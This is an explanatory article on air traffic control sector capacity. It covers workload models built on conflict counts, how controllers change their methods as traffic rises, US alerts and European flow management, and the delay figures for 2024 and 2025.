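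The number of conflicts can be estimated by placing an imaginary box around each aircraft that moves with it, and counting a conflict whenever another aircraft enters the box. The researchers used distances of 7 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, so the box is 14 nautical miles wide and 2,000 feet high. At an average closing speed of 440 knots, it sweeps through about 2,030 cubic nautical miles of airspace in an hour, relative to the other traffic.

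A sector of Q cubic miles with N aircraft contains N/Q aircraft per cubic mile on average, so one aircraft's box meets 2,030 × N/Q others in an hour. Multiplying by N counts every conflict twice, because each conflict involves two aircraft. Halving the result gives about 1,014 × N²/Q conflicts an hour, so conflicts increase with the square of the number of aircraft.

One correction is needed because the number of aircraft fluctuates. A sector with an average of 8 may have 6 at one moment and 10 at another. The average of 6² and 10² is 68, which is more than 8² = 64, so the busy moments add more conflicts than the quiet ones save. If aircraft arrive at random, the correction is to replace N² with N² + N, where N is now the average. Writing B for the constant 1,014, converted from conflicts per hour to conflicts per second, the total share of the controller's time is:

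G = G_b + τ_t N/T + τ_r N/P + τ_c B(N² + N)/Q

The researchers' example is a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles that takes 20 minutes to cross. The task times are the same as before (15 seconds per flight, 2 seconds every five minutes and 50 seconds per conflict). There are about 7 conflicts an hour with 8 aircraft and nearly 28 with 16. The table shows the share of the controller's time each kind of work takes.

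| Kind of work | 8 aircraft | 12 aircraft | 16 aircraft | 20 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Transit | 10.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Recurring | 5.3% | 8.0% | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| Conflict | 10.1% | 22.0% | 38.3% | 59.1% |
| Total (before rounding) | 35.5% | 55.0% | 79.0% | 107.5% |

When the number of aircraft doubles from 8 to 16, transit and recurring work double but conflict work nearly quadruples, so the total rises from 35.5 to 79 per cent. Adding four aircraft raises the total by about 20 percentage points in a sector with 8, but by more than 28 points in a sector with 16, which takes it above 100 per cent. A controller who judged the sector's limit from an afternoon with 8 aircraft would probably set it too high, for the same reason that CAPAN can go wrong on a quiet day.

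The researchers put the limit at 80 per cent because controllers in Schmidt's simulations had reported that a sector was full at about that level. Other researchers prefer 70 per cent. Solving the equation for N gives a capacity of about 16 aircraft at 80 per cent and between 14 and 15 at 70 per cent.

The model also shows that the MAP values of the time didn't account properly for sector size. In the northeastern sectors that the researchers studied, the most common values were 15 and 16, whatever the size of the sector. With the same parameters, 16 aircraft in a sector of 1,000 cubic nautical miles would have ten times as many conflicts as in a sector of 10,000. In the smaller sector, the conflict work alone would need almost four controllers' full attention, so the sector would be overloaded long before the number of aircraft triggered an alert.

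### Does the model fit real traffic?

In 2013, Welch and colleagues fitted an updated version of the model to traffic across the continental United States. They used the ten busiest days of 2007 at each of the country's 20 en route centres, which gave 9,170 daily peaks for individual sectors. Of these peaks, 94.95 per cent were at or below the capacity the model calculated.

This is weaker confirmation than it sounds because the researchers had tuned the fit to aim for 95 per cent. A better test is how closely the calculated capacities follow the peaks, which they exceeded by an average of 5.6 aircraft. When the researchers fitted a model that counted only transit work, as the 36-second rule does, the average gap was 17 aircraft. Part of that difference arises because they fitted the simpler model to stay above 98.5 per cent of the peaks instead of 95, but the full model still seems to follow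 the traffic much better.

Peak counts are an imperfect guide to capacity because they show how many aircraft controllers did handle, which may be fewer than they could have handled or more than was wise. Many sectors never had enough traffic to reach their limit. In others, the alerts had probably kept traffic down. The researchers acknowledge that the old MAP limit influenced the traffic flows they observed, so a model fitted to those flows will partly reproduce that limit.

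The fit also did not determine how the work divides between the four kinds, because the model can give almost the same capacities if transit work takes longer and conflicts take less time. The researchers compared two sets of parameters that fitted the traffic about equally well. The first had 11 seconds of transit work per flight, and the second had 14 seconds and a smaller allowance for conflicts. The average capacity differed by only 2 per cent between the two, although conflict work was 34 per cent lower and transit work 24 per cent higher in the second set.

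This ambiguity hardly matters for setting a limit on the number of aircraft, but it matters a good deal for deciding whether to automate handoffs or conflict resolution, because the model could support either choice. The two papers also differ on which kind of work is largest. With the 2007 parameters, conflicts are the largest part of the work in a typical sector near capacity. The 2013 paper attributes most of the work in most sectors to handoffs and coordination, and finds that conflicts dominate in small sectors and recurring work in large ones. In either case, the conflict term contains a square because it counts pairs of aircraft, but it is uncertain how many aircraft it takes before conflicts outweigh all other work.

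### An alert, not a ceiling

Sectors may exceed the numbers these calculations produce. The FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, part of its current order on running air traffic facilities, defines the MAP as a "numerical trigger value" for notifying staff that a sector's efficiency may suffer during a particular period. Staff must look at least an hour ahead, analyse the alerts and record the serious ones, including what action they decided on, "if any". Nothing in that part of the order forbids a sector to hold more aircraft than its MAP. Staff may accept the extra traffic for a short time, delay flights or add controllers.

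The way the software raises alerts is another reason not to read the MAP as a ceiling. The software predicts the number of aircraft for every minute and compares the busiest minute of each 15-minute interval with the MAP (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014, *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*), so one crowded minute can put the whole interval on alert. The FAA's 2014 order advised staff to restrict traffic mainly when the count would stay at or above the MAP for more than about five minutes.

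The MAP can change. A centre may adjust the national model's baseline if its traffic managers and representatives of the controllers' area agree and document their reasons. Staff can also change the value for the day. The FAA lists storms, turbulence and navigation equipment failures as possible reasons, and requires the centre to tell the national command centre. ICAO similarly distinguishes strategic capacity, which planners set for a season or a year under normal conditions, from operational capacity, which staff recalculate as conditions change.

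How far to lower the value in bad weather is largely a matter of judgement. Welch and colleagues tried to calculate the reduction by extending their equation to include the work of rerouting and coordinating flights around storms. In their model, capacity falls steeply as storms block more of the sector and drops quickly to zero once they block about 80 per cent of it. They proposed warning traffic managers of such reductions up to two hours ahead.

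Traffic managers told Hanson and colleagues that the MAP was often not updated in the software during bad weather, even when they had knowingly lowered the amount of traffic they would accept. These accounts are anecdotal and predate the 2018 change. If they are accurate, the software was comparing forecasts with a limit that the managers had already stopped using.

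## What do controllers do differently as traffic rises towards the limit?

In a study of approach controllers published in 1971, the French ergonomist Jean-Claude Sperandio found that they changed their method as traffic increased. A rule that allows 36 seconds for each flight does not account for this change. The change lets a controller handle more aircraft than a calculation from light traffic would suggest, but it can also hide how close the controller is to the limit.

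### From tailored routes to a standard one

*Problems in the Assessment of Mental Load* (Bainbridge, 1974) describes Sperandio's comparison of how controllers handled four and eight aircraft. With four, they used "direct" routing, finding each aircraft's shortest way to the runway. With eight, they sent aircraft to a stack, where arrivals circle at different altitudes, and then along a standard approach. The two methods were equally safe, but the standard one required less knowledge of each aircraft.

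Four tailored routes can cross in four different places, and whether two aircraft meet depends on how fast each one flies and descends. In a holding stack, altitude alone keeps the aircraft apart, and the controller mainly has to know which one leaves next.

According to Mogford, the controllers considered aircraft performance, geographical data and altitude in light traffic, but only the most critical data, such as altitude, as traffic increased. Mogford calls them en route controllers, but Bainbridge's description is more likely to be right, because the study was about bringing aircraft to a runway.

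Sperandio also found that the controllers' messages became simpler and less repetitive, and that colleagues at the same station divided the work differently. Despite the simpler messages, standard routing involved more talking than direct routing, most of it routine. A workload measure based on radio time, like the one in Brazil's capacity formula, might therefore rise just when a controller has switched to an easier method.

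The saving partly disadvantages pilots, because an aircraft in a stack flies further than one on a direct route. In the field studies Sperandio later reviewed, controllers repeatedly gave up secondary objectives to protect the main one. This matches the FAA's order of priority for controllers' duties.

A method that takes less effort can work just as well, though. Bainbridge cites a 1965 experiment by Leplat and Bisseret, who asked experienced controllers to find conflicts using paper strips, one per flight. Some controllers grouped the strips by area and others by altitude. Those who grouped by altitude were faster and seemed to foresee conflicts earlier. Ten aircraft in level flight form 45 pairs, but if five are at one altitude and five at another, only 20 of those pairs could conflict.

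### How workload changes the method, and the method changes workload

In *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load*, Sperandio (1978) explained these changes as a feedback loop. More traffic raises controllers' workload, and they respond by using procedures that take less effort and relaxing some of the quality standards they set themselves. Their workload then falls, or at least rises more slowly than the traffic. According to Sperandio, controllers use this loop to avoid sudden overload.

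Suppose an aircraft on a direct route takes 120 seconds of a controller's attention in every ten minutes, and one on a standard route takes 60. (These figures are invented, and they ignore the fact that conflict work grows faster than traffic.) Four aircraft on direct routes would take 480 of the 600 seconds available, or 80 per cent. Eight on direct routes would take 960 seconds, which is more than the controller has, but eight on standard routes would take 480, so the controller could handle twice the traffic with the same workload.

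In this example, a planner who timed the controller with four aircraft would set the limit at five (600 ÷ 120), while one who timed the same controller with eight would set it at ten. Measuring in light traffic can therefore make a sector's capacity look too low, because the controller is still using a slower method. Conflicts are also rare in light traffic, which makes capacity look too high. Which error is larger depends on the sector and on how many faster methods the controller has.

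Bainbridge adds that controllers must choose a method that handles the traffic well enough and takes no more effort than they can manage at that moment. A tired controller may need a less demanding method for traffic that would have been comfortable an hour earlier. Sperandio noted that experienced controllers switch to less demanding methods sooner than inexperienced ones.

Researchers disagree about whether controllers change their methods to limit their workload or to maintain their performance. The National Research Council describes a 1993 model by Rouse and colleagues in which people adapt to keep their perceived workload within bounds, and accept poorer performance if necessary. The Council argues that this account is incomplete, and cites Sperandio's work as evidence that controllers may change procedures to keep performance acceptable. The difference matters for safety because controllers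 who put performance first will work harder before they let standards slip, so their workload gives early warning. If they put limiting their workload first, quality may fall while they still report a moderate workload.

Loft, Sanderson and colleagues (2007) reviewed the research in *Modeling and Predicting Mental Workload in En Route Air Traffic Control* and built a model around this kind of self-management. In their model, workload depends on both the traffic and the controller's capacity to set priorities, manage mental resources and regulate performance. If they are right, no score calculated from traffic alone, such as dynamic density, can predict workload exactly, however many features it includes. But their model is harder to test than a formula, because when a predicted overload doesn't occur, either the controller may have adapted or the model may be wrong, and researchers can't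 tell which unless they also recorded the controller's methods.

### Did the controllers choose to change, or did they have to?

Runway capacity could also explain Sperandio's results. A runway can take only so many arrivals, so the controller may have to stack eight aircraft even with attention to spare.

Mogford describes a study from the same year that partly supports this explanation. Coeterier had approach controllers put between four and seven arrivals in order for each of two simulated runways. Three military airfields restricted the airspace around one runway. Controllers' strategies became more alike as traffic increased, as Sperandio would predict, but they were more alike at the restricted runway at every level of traffic. Coeterier's explanation was that crowded or restricted airspace leaves controllers few workable solutions to choose from.

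Both explanations are probably partly true. A shortage of space can force controllers to use a stack, but it doesn't force them to shorten their messages or divide the work differently. It also doesn't explain why experienced controllers switch sooner.

Recent data from live traffic show a similar change. *Empirical exploration of air traffic and human dynamics in terminal airspaces* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2017) analysed flight tracks and controllers' communications around Guangzhou in China, and identified four phases of traffic: free-flow, smooth, semi-stable and congested. In the congested phase, controllers relied on heading changes and holding, and fewer aircraft left the airspace per hour even though more were inside it. The researchers attribute the controllers' behaviour to mental strategies for regulating their own work, much as Sperandio did, but a full runway or route could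 produce the same pattern.

### What happens when the cheaper methods run out?

According to the National Research Council, a controller can still drop peripheral tasks, leave more space between aircraft, stack them, refuse to let more into the sector, or ask a colleague to take over a task. If the controller does none of these, more traffic may lead to errors.

Most of these options only move the work elsewhere or delay it. Suppose 60 aircraft an hour enter a controller's sector and each takes 12 minutes to cross, so 12 are inside at a time. If the next sector's controller refuses handoffs to limit their own workload, and each aircraft has to wait another 6 minutes, the first controller has 18 aircraft at a time. If the first controller then refuses traffic too, the delay spreads back to earlier sectors.

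Postponing work can also create more of it. A controller who sees a conflict ten minutes ahead may be able to prevent it by stopping one aircraft's climb. With two minutes left, the same conflict may require urgent turns for both aircraft and further instructions to return them to their routes. Coeterier's results suggest that dense traffic requires earlier planning because few solutions are available, but an overloaded controller has less time to plan. Overload also delays handoffs, which leaves the receiving controller little time to impose conditions before the aircraft arrives.

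Controllers keep a mental image of the traffic, which they call "the picture" and researchers call situation awareness. It includes where each aircraft is, what its crew has permission to do and where it will be in a few minutes. The picture goes out of date quickly unless the controller keeps scanning. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close by 15 nautical miles a minute, so a pair that was 20 miles apart at the controller's last glance could be at the 5-mile minimum separation a minute later.

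A controller who loses the picture no longer knows which aircraft need attention next, and has to react to calls and alerts as they come. SKYbrary's *Controller Workload* lists the effects of overwork as difficulty keeping situation awareness, overlooked hazards, errors of judgement, confusion and being unable to cope with a sudden increase in work.

Bainbridge wrote in 1974 that researchers knew little about how performance breaks down. In Bartlett's wartime research on fatigue, the organisation of the work failed first. People still carried out each operation adequately, but in the wrong order or at the wrong time. In other early studies, people left out infrequent tasks, concentrated on a few aspects of the job or checked the same values repeatedly. Researchers nevertheless generally assumed that the individual tasks suffered first, because people worked so fast that they made mistakes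 or shortened their messages until nobody could understand them.

If overload has the same effect on controllers, it may be hard to detect over the radio, because a clearance can be correct and clearly spoken but still come too late. Repeated checking would also take time from a controller who already has too little, which would turn Sperandio's loop into a vicious circle. But Bainbridge cautions that people don't necessarily fail in the same way when overloaded as when tired.

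### Adding aircraft until the controller stops

Researchers from the FAA and NASA looked for the limit directly by letting aircraft keep entering a simulated sector until the controller ended the run. They ran the simulation with twelve en route controllers at an FAA centre in New Jersey in late 2006 and early 2007, and presented this analysis at an aeronautics congress in 2008. Each run began with 5 aircraft and could reach 50 after 50 minutes. The fictional sector took 12 minutes to cross. The researchers assumed a MAP of 21, three more than the 36-second rule's maximum.

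The controllers worked alone or in pairs, used one of three sets of equipment, and spoke to pilots or sent them text messages. Every two minutes they rated their workload from 1 to 10. The researchers told them that a 6 meant they were about to enter a range where mistakes were more likely, and asked them to stop when they reached the highest workload they could manage.

All but a few runs ended with more than 21 aircraft in the sector. The last rating was usually between 5 and 10, but in four runs it was between 2 and 4. Those controllers may have expected trouble and stopped early, or used the scale differently.

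The researchers also calculated a complexity score from the traffic, the staffing and the means of communication. The score explained 74 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 65 per cent when they replaced the other traffic features with the aircraft count. They then compared the score with losses of separation, defined as two aircraft being less than 3 miles and 1,000 feet apart.

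| Complexity score | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 to just under 4 | No losses of separation |
| 4 | Two losses |
| 5 and above | Most of the losses |
| Just over 5 to just under 9 | Range of average scores when controllers ended their runs |

On average, the controllers continued until traffic reached the range where most of the losses of separation occurred. They were willing to handle more aircraft than the MAP, but they could not always keep them apart.

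The researchers associated the range without losses with about 24 aircraft, which they called a conservative estimate. Using 24 as a limit would still be risky, because in the same simulation the MAP of 21 corresponded to a complexity score of about 5, where losses were occurring. Aircraft count and complexity were only loosely related, so 24 well-spaced aircraft could be easier to handle than 21 on awkward courses.

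The controllers were also using unfamiliar airspace, displays and separation standards, which may have caused some of the errors. Nobody was in danger, so they may have continued longer than they would have with real passengers. The study is better evidence for the order of events, with errors appearing before most controllers stopped, than for the number of aircraft a real sector can hold.

### Is the decline gradual or sudden?

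Lee, Mercer and colleagues (2005), in *A Non-Linear Relationship Between Controller Workload, Task Load, and Traffic Density*, found that rated workload rose in a step as the number of aircraft increased, so several extra aircraft may make little difference before a few more produce a jump. Their data came from a June 2004 simulation of a system that makes some crews responsible for their own separation, so the step may come at a different traffic level in ordinary control. They warned that extrapolating in a straight line from lighter traffic would probably underestimate workload, as with a CAPAN curve fitted to a quiet day.

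Fürstenau and Radüntz (2021), in *Power law model for subjective mental workload*, compared ISA ratings with the amount of radio communication and found a smooth curve rather than a step. In a power law, doubling the communication always multiplies the rating by the same factor, so there is no threshold. This doesn't contradict the step, because the two studies measured different things. If one more aircraft makes a controller talk much more, workload can rise smoothly with radio communication and still jump with the number of aircraft.

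Measured workload can also level off while traffic continues to increase. *Indexing Mental Workload During Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks* (2020) describes a workload index calculated from brain activity. Among participants who reported that their workload varied, the index distinguished 35 aircraft an hour from 45, but not 45 from 55. These participants may have switched to methods that take less effort, as their training prepares them to do, or they may already have been working as hard as they could. The index may also have reached the top of its useful range. A level reading could therefore come from a controller who is coping or from one who has begun to leave work undone.

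These results concern workload, and performance may change differently. Records from real sectors link complexity with errors but don't show a threshold. Mogford cites a study by Grossberg, who asked 97 controllers at the Chicago centre what made their sectors difficult and built an index from the four factors they rated highest. Over 21 months, the index correlated at 0.74 with the number of operational errors (losses of separation attributed to air traffic control) in each sector. Difficult sectors may also have had more traffic, and so more opportunities for error.

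The feedback loop could plausibly explain why a gradual rise in traffic can end in a sudden decline. As long as controllers can switch to methods that take less effort, they can keep aircraft safely apart, and an observer who looks only at separation sees no change. Once they run out of such methods, the next few aircraft add work that they can't offset. To test this properly, researchers would need to record methods, workload and errors in the same runs, including some that continue well past the point where controllers would normally stop.

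### Do controllers notice in time to ask for help?

Some controllers anticipate overload. The experienced controllers in Sperandio's research adapted early, and those who ended their runs after low ratings may have been acting on what they expected. But Bartlett found that tired people didn't notice that their methods had changed and their performance had worsened. If overload has the same effect, controllers' judgement of their own work becomes less reliable when they most need it.

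Forecasting is also difficult near saturation. Yang and colleagues found signs of chaos in potential conflicts and in controllers' communications during the semi-stable and congested phases. Small differences grow quickly in a chaotic system, so a controller who can manage the present traffic may still mispredict the next ten minutes.

A controller who recognises the problem still has to take time to explain the traffic to a helper, and that time is harder to spare when the request comes late. Some controllers never ask for help, including the one who was covering two positions before an airliner and an army helicopter collided at Washington in January 2025.

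Sperandio suggested that researchers could measure workload indirectly by changes in a controller's method. A supervisor could do the same, because they can see a stack forming or the gaps between aircraft widening, and hear messages getting shorter. These changes begin while the controller can still switch to methods that take less effort, so a supervisor who notices them could have time to offer help before the controller asks.

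## What happens when more aircraft are expected than a sector can take?

Starting hours in advance, flow management staff compare the traffic forecast for each sector with the sector's limit. If the forecast exceeds the limit, they can delay, space out or reroute flights before they reach the sector. A supervisor who sees a controller struggling may have only a few minutes to help.

### An American alert, from forecast to review

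Each en route centre in the United States has a traffic management unit that watches the forecasts for all its sectors. The FAA recommends looking 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead. Most of the aircraft would already be in the air with much less notice, while a forecast made much earlier would depend on many flights whose departure times could still change.

Suppose it is 2 pm and a sector has a MAP of 15. The software forecasts 17 aircraft at 3:50, so it raises an alert for the whole 15-minute interval from 3:45 to 4:00. The alert is red if aircraft already in the air are enough to exceed 15, and yellow if the total exceeds 15 only after counting flights that have not taken off. A yellow alert is less certain because some of those flights may leave late or not at all, and easier to resolve because they can still wait at the gate.

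The staff then work through these steps:

1. They analyse the interval, estimate the effect on the sector and recommend a response.
2. For a red alert, they tell the sector's supervisors and controllers what to expect and what they recommend. For a yellow alert, they do so only if abnormal operations will make the sector less able to handle its traffic efficiently.
3. They take action, or decide that the sector can accept the traffic.
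4. They log each red alert and keep the entry for 45 days. It includes the analysis, the time they gave notice, any action, and how the sector was staffed.
5. Afterwards, they use a minute-by-minute record of the sector to judge how their action, or their decision not to act, affected the sector and the airlines.

The log must also show any period when staff had switched off alert notifications. Otherwise, a reviewer couldn't tell an afternoon with no alerts from one when nobody received them.

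If the same sector raises an alert at the same time every day, the FAA requires further analysis. The centre may redraw the sector, spread the traffic over other routes or ask airlines to change their operations. If it can't solve the problem alone, for example because a neighbouring facility won't agree, it sends a regional office a study of what it has tried. The office then has 60 days to send a draft action plan to the national command centre. Without this process, staff could delay the same flights every afternoon for years, and each day's decision would look reasonable by itself.

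Alerts also take up the staff's attention. Traffic specialists told Gilbo and colleagues that alerts flickered, because the software updates its forecast every minute and a change of one or two flights can switch an alert on or off. The researchers proposed a rule that ignores the fixed 15-minute intervals. In one version, an alert starts when three overloaded minutes fall close together and ends after three normal minutes in a row. On a real forecast for a sector with a MAP of 15, the existing rule put an entire busy hour on alert, while the new one marked only 23 minutes. This shows that the rule filters out brief peaks, but it doesn't show that controllers had trouble in the minutes that remained.

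### Hourly limits and short peaks in Europe

European centres commonly declare how many aircraft may enter a sector in an hour. SKYbrary's *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* (2025) gives an example of how this can fail. A sector with a capacity of 40 an hour expects 31 aircraft in one hour and 30 in the next, both within the limit. But if most of the 31 arrive late in the first hour and most of the 30 arrive early in the second, the controller is overloaded in between. Starting a new count every half hour would reveal this overload, though shorter peaks could still go unnoticed.

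Occupancy counts show short peaks, including some too short to act on. Opening another sector for five minutes would create more work than it saved. Some centres therefore set one limit for sustained traffic and a higher one for peaks. Senger, in *The Luxembourg high*, described how this worked in 2013 at Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre, where she was a controller. Traffic could exceed the sustained limit for up to five minutes, but it was not supposed to exceed the peak limit. If the limits were 12 and 14, for instance, the sector could hold 13 aircraft for four minutes but not for ten, and it was never supposed to hold 15.

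When Maastricht's staff expected an overload, they first went through the list of flights. They checked how many would climb or descend, whether the traffic would bunch in one part of the sector, and whether the military had activity planned. If they decided to act, they usually kept a few short flights below a certain altitude so that those flights never entered the sector. Senger writes that this measure, called level capping, often avoided broader restrictions that would have delayed traffic for hours.

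Under Pierre's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025), Eurocontrol's central flow unit drafts a plan for each day two days ahead and prepares a fuller one the day before. ENAIRE, which provides air traffic control in Spain, explains the procedure to airlines flying there in its *Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* (2026). The flow unit first tries rerouting flights or limiting their altitude (level capping), and delays them on the ground only when it has no other option.

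It does this with departure slots. Filing a flight plan counts as requesting one. Two hours before the flight is due to leave its stand, a computer sends the airline and the airport a takeoff time. The aircraft may take off from 5 minutes before that time to 10 minutes after it. If it can't, the tower refuses permission to start the engines until the flight has a new slot. The system also suspends flights that nobody reports as airborne within a set time, which frees their slots for others. Airlines must comply with their slots, whereas American staff may let traffic exceed a MAP.

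### Forty-six flights for forty places

Suppose a sector's declared capacity is 40 flights an hour, and airlines have filed 46 to enter it between 10:00 and 11:00, evenly spaced about 78 seconds apart. To keep within capacity, the computer has to space them 90 seconds apart. European rules normally give slots in the order in which flights were due to enter the sector, so each flight waits a little longer than the one before.

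| Flight | Planned entry | Entry with a slot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 | None |
| 23rd | 10:28:42 | 10:33:00 | 4 min 18 s |
| 40th | 10:50:52 | 10:58:30 | 7 min 38 s |
| 41st | 10:52:10 | 11:00:00 | 7 min 50 s |
| 46th | 10:58:42 | 11:07:30 | 8 min 48 s |

The flights wait at their departure airports, which may be in several countries. If the 46th flight needs 50 minutes to reach the sector, its takeoff moves from about 10:09 to about 10:18. The average wait is 4.4 minutes, and the total is just over 200 minutes.

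Six flights now enter after 11:00 and take up places in the next hour. If airlines had filed 30 evenly spaced flights for that hour, 18 of them would also wait, and the queue would clear at about 11:35. Total delay would rise to 288 minutes across 63 flights. If the next hour were already full, with 40 flights, each would wait nine minutes, and the delay would continue until a quieter hour.

The computer can't give a takeoff time to an aircraft that has already taken off. If 10 of the 46 were in the air, the other 36 would have to share the remaining 30 places and would wait nearly six minutes on average. Short flights are more likely to wait than long ones because they are more often still on the ground when the flow unit acts.

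Staff could avoid the queue by keeping six flights out of the sector, perhaps by level-capping four and rerouting two. No flight would wait, but those six would probably burn more fuel, and the sectors that took them would need spare capacity. The flow unit also has a middle option, the "cherry pick" regulation described in Eurocontrol's *Updates the ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025). Staff select particular flights to delay and exempt the rest. This suits a short peak, where delaying a few flights may be enough.

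### Why is it better to wait on the ground?

Controllers can also delay aircraft in the air by putting them in a holding pattern or requiring more space between them. American controllers call the second method miles-in-trail. At 450 knots, an aircraft covers 15 nautical miles in two minutes, so a spacing of 15 miles limits one stream of traffic to 30 aircraft an hour. A spacing of 20 miles lowers the limit to between 22 and 23.

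The controller of the previous sector has to slow or turn aircraft to create these gaps, so the extra work spreads back to earlier sectors, as it does when a controller refuses handoffs. Aircraft waiting in the air still burn fuel and take up airspace, and a controller has to keep them apart from each other and from other traffic.

An aircraft at the gate burns little or no fuel and needs no separation from airborne traffic. It can keep waiting if the problem lasts longer than expected, whereas an aircraft in a holding pattern eventually has to land somewhere. Delaying aircraft on the ground therefore reduces the total work for controllers, while delaying them in the air mostly shifts work to another controller.

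The disadvantage of delaying flights on the ground is that staff have to decide earlier, on a less reliable forecast. Suppose they delay a two-hour flight by 30 minutes because of a storm near its destination. If the storm clears while the aircraft is on its way, the sector has an empty place that nobody can fill, and the passengers have been delayed unnecessarily. If a few aircraft had been holding nearby, a controller could have given the place to one of them at once. So some delay in the air can be worthwhile near a busy airport, even though waiting on the ground is cheaper per minute.

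### The price in minutes

Eurocontrol's *Monthly Briefing July 2025* (2025) defines flow delay as the delay from holding flights on the ground because expected traffic exceeds the declared capacity of an airport or sector. Delays caused by a late crew or a slow turnaround don't count. Eurocontrol's *European Aviation Overview 2025* (2026) has the latest full-year figures. The European Union's target covers only en route delay, so it shouldn't be compared with the total of 2.4 minutes.

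| Measure for 2025 | What it covers | Minutes per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Flow delay | En route only | 1.7 |
| Flow delay | Airports only | 0.7 |
| Flow delay | En route and airports | 2.4 |
| EU target | En route only | 0.9 |

En route delay was nearly twice the target, although it was 21 per cent lower than in 2024 despite 4 per cent more flights. The comparison with the target is not exact, because the average also includes countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Eurocontrol attributes 58 per cent of en route delay to capacity and staffing, and 28 per cent to weather. Much of the rest came from disruptions such as strikes in France and Serbia.

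Most flights have no en route delay and a few have a lot, so an average of 1.7 minutes understates the wait for those affected. The *Performance Review Report* (2025), by the Performance Review Commission, an independent body within Eurocontrol, gives an average en route delay of 2.13 minutes for 2024. Only 12.6 per cent of flights had any en route delay, and those waited about 17 minutes on average. The Commission puts the total at 22.4 million minutes and the cost at €2.8 billion, or about €125 a minute. At that rate, en route delay in 2025 would have cost around €2.4 billion.

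Delay is also concentrated in a few places. In 2024, five of Europe's 65 area control centres produced 45.5 per cent of en route delay while handling 10.6 per cent of the flight hours. The Commission argues that adding capacity at such centres would cost much less than it would save. In 2025, France accounted for 36 per cent of the delay, and the average en route delay for flights through the Marseille centre was 2.6 minutes.

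The EU target falls from 0.7 minutes in 2026 to 0.6 in 2027 and 0.5 in 2028 and 2029, according to Zenner (2025), of Eurocontrol. The Commission's March 2025 forecasts were much higher, falling from 2.54 minutes in 2025 to 1.03 in 2029. The forecast for 2025 turned out to be too high by about a third, so the later ones may be too high as well. Flow delay in the summer of 2026 was 17 per cent lower than a year earlier, despite record traffic, according to Ecorazzi's *European aviation posts busiest summer on record in 2026* (2026), which cites Eurocontrol. But that figure doesn't separate en route delay from delay at airports, and one good summer would not bring the annual average down to 0.7 minutes.

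The breakdown of delays by cause is less reliable than the totals. If a storm halves a sector's capacity and there aren't enough controllers to open another sector, the centre can record the delay as weather, although more staff would have reduced it. The Commission has complained about this for some time. It expected a new code to show when more controllers could have provided more capacity, but had seen no similar progress on delays recorded as weather. Many countries' incentive schemes exclude weather delays, so a provider may do better financially by recording a mixed case as weather.

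Cyprus Mail's *European air traffic delays more than double in a decade* (2025) reports a claim by IATA, the airlines' association, that staffing and capacity shortfalls caused 87 per cent of the delay due to air traffic control providers in 2024. The Commission's figures for the same year add up to about 52 per cent. Most of the difference probably arises because IATA counts only delay that it attributes to providers, while the Commission counts all en route flow delay, including the 36 per cent recorded as weather.

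### When the forecast is wrong

Flow management depends on knowing when aircraft will take off. Eurocontrol's *Monthly Network Operations Report* (2026) measured the accuracy of takeoff predictions in December 2025 at 33 airports that share their departure planning with the flow unit. The predictions were off by an average of 11.2 minutes, ranging from 7.7 at Copenhagen to 16.7 at Lisbon. Errors at other airports may well be larger, because the flow unit knows less about their departures.

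If an aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross a sector, a forecast that is off by 11 minutes places it there at almost entirely the wrong time. Some of these errors cancel out because another aircraft fills the gap left by a late one, so an hourly count can be fairly accurate even when the forecast for a particular minute is poor. However, short peaks show up only in the minute-by-minute forecast.

Slots don't remove the problem, even if every flight complies. A flight with a takeoff time of 10:00 may leave as late as 10:10, and one with a takeoff time of 10:15 may leave as early as 10:10. So two flights that the computer placed 15 minutes apart can reach the sector together.

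More aircraft may also enter than the plan allowed. Some take off outside their slots, arrive at a different altitude or take a shorter route that another controller offered them. A cherry pick regulation exempts flights whose plans arrive after it has started, so they can fill the space that staff have just cleared. Other flights do not operate at all, as happened with 5.2 per cent of those scheduled in December 2025. A manager who has learned to expect a few missing flights may accept 42 for 40 places, but the sector will then have two too many on a day when they all arrive.

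Restrictions can themselves create traffic peaks. When Maastricht limited traffic through a new sector in April 2013, staff found that flights bunched up towards the end of the restricted periods. They expected the same flights to be more spread out if they lifted the limit.

Staff correct many of these problems by hand. In December 2025, airlines, towers and local flow managers sent 26,000 requests to the flow unit's electronic helpdesk, and the ones it processed saved an average of 29 minutes each. Eurocontrol says its operations centre reduced en route flow delay by 13.5 per cent that month through direct action. This is the centre's own estimate of its effect, and it depends on an assumption about how much delay there would have been otherwise.

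### Caution and the pressure to accept more

Managers often declare a capacity below what a sector could handle on a good day, because forecasts are uncertain and aircraft counts don't measure complexity. In a hypothetical example from SKYbrary, a sector could take 45 aircraft an hour in smooth, level traffic. Its managers might declare 38 to allow for bunching, or 30 if a seasonal airport nearby adds many climbs and descents. On an easy day, some flights then have to wait even though the controller has time for them.

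Maastricht's new sector shows how hard it is to choose the right margin. The centre opened it at 75 per cent of its expected capacity, with limits of 45 aircraft an hour and 9 at once. Controllers soon said they could take more, but managers kept those limits for several days so that as many controllers as possible could work the sector in lighter traffic. A week after the sector opened, the centre raised the limits to 55 an hour and 14 at once.

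Controllers later became worried about traffic descending towards Paris, and the centre suspended the new arrangement while it investigated. Their early feedback had been sincere, but after a week of mostly restricted traffic they had not seen everything that could go wrong.

Senger asks whether the choice between safety and revenue should be made by the managers who defend the figures to governments or the controllers who have to work with them. AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions* reports IATA's estimate that delays related to air traffic control cost airlines and passengers €16.1 billion between 2015 and October 2025. Providers also face financial pressure from EU targets for their own costs. Their trade association, CANSO, argues in *New EU report highlights need for greater investment in Europe's air traffic* that more realistic targets would let them invest in capacity.

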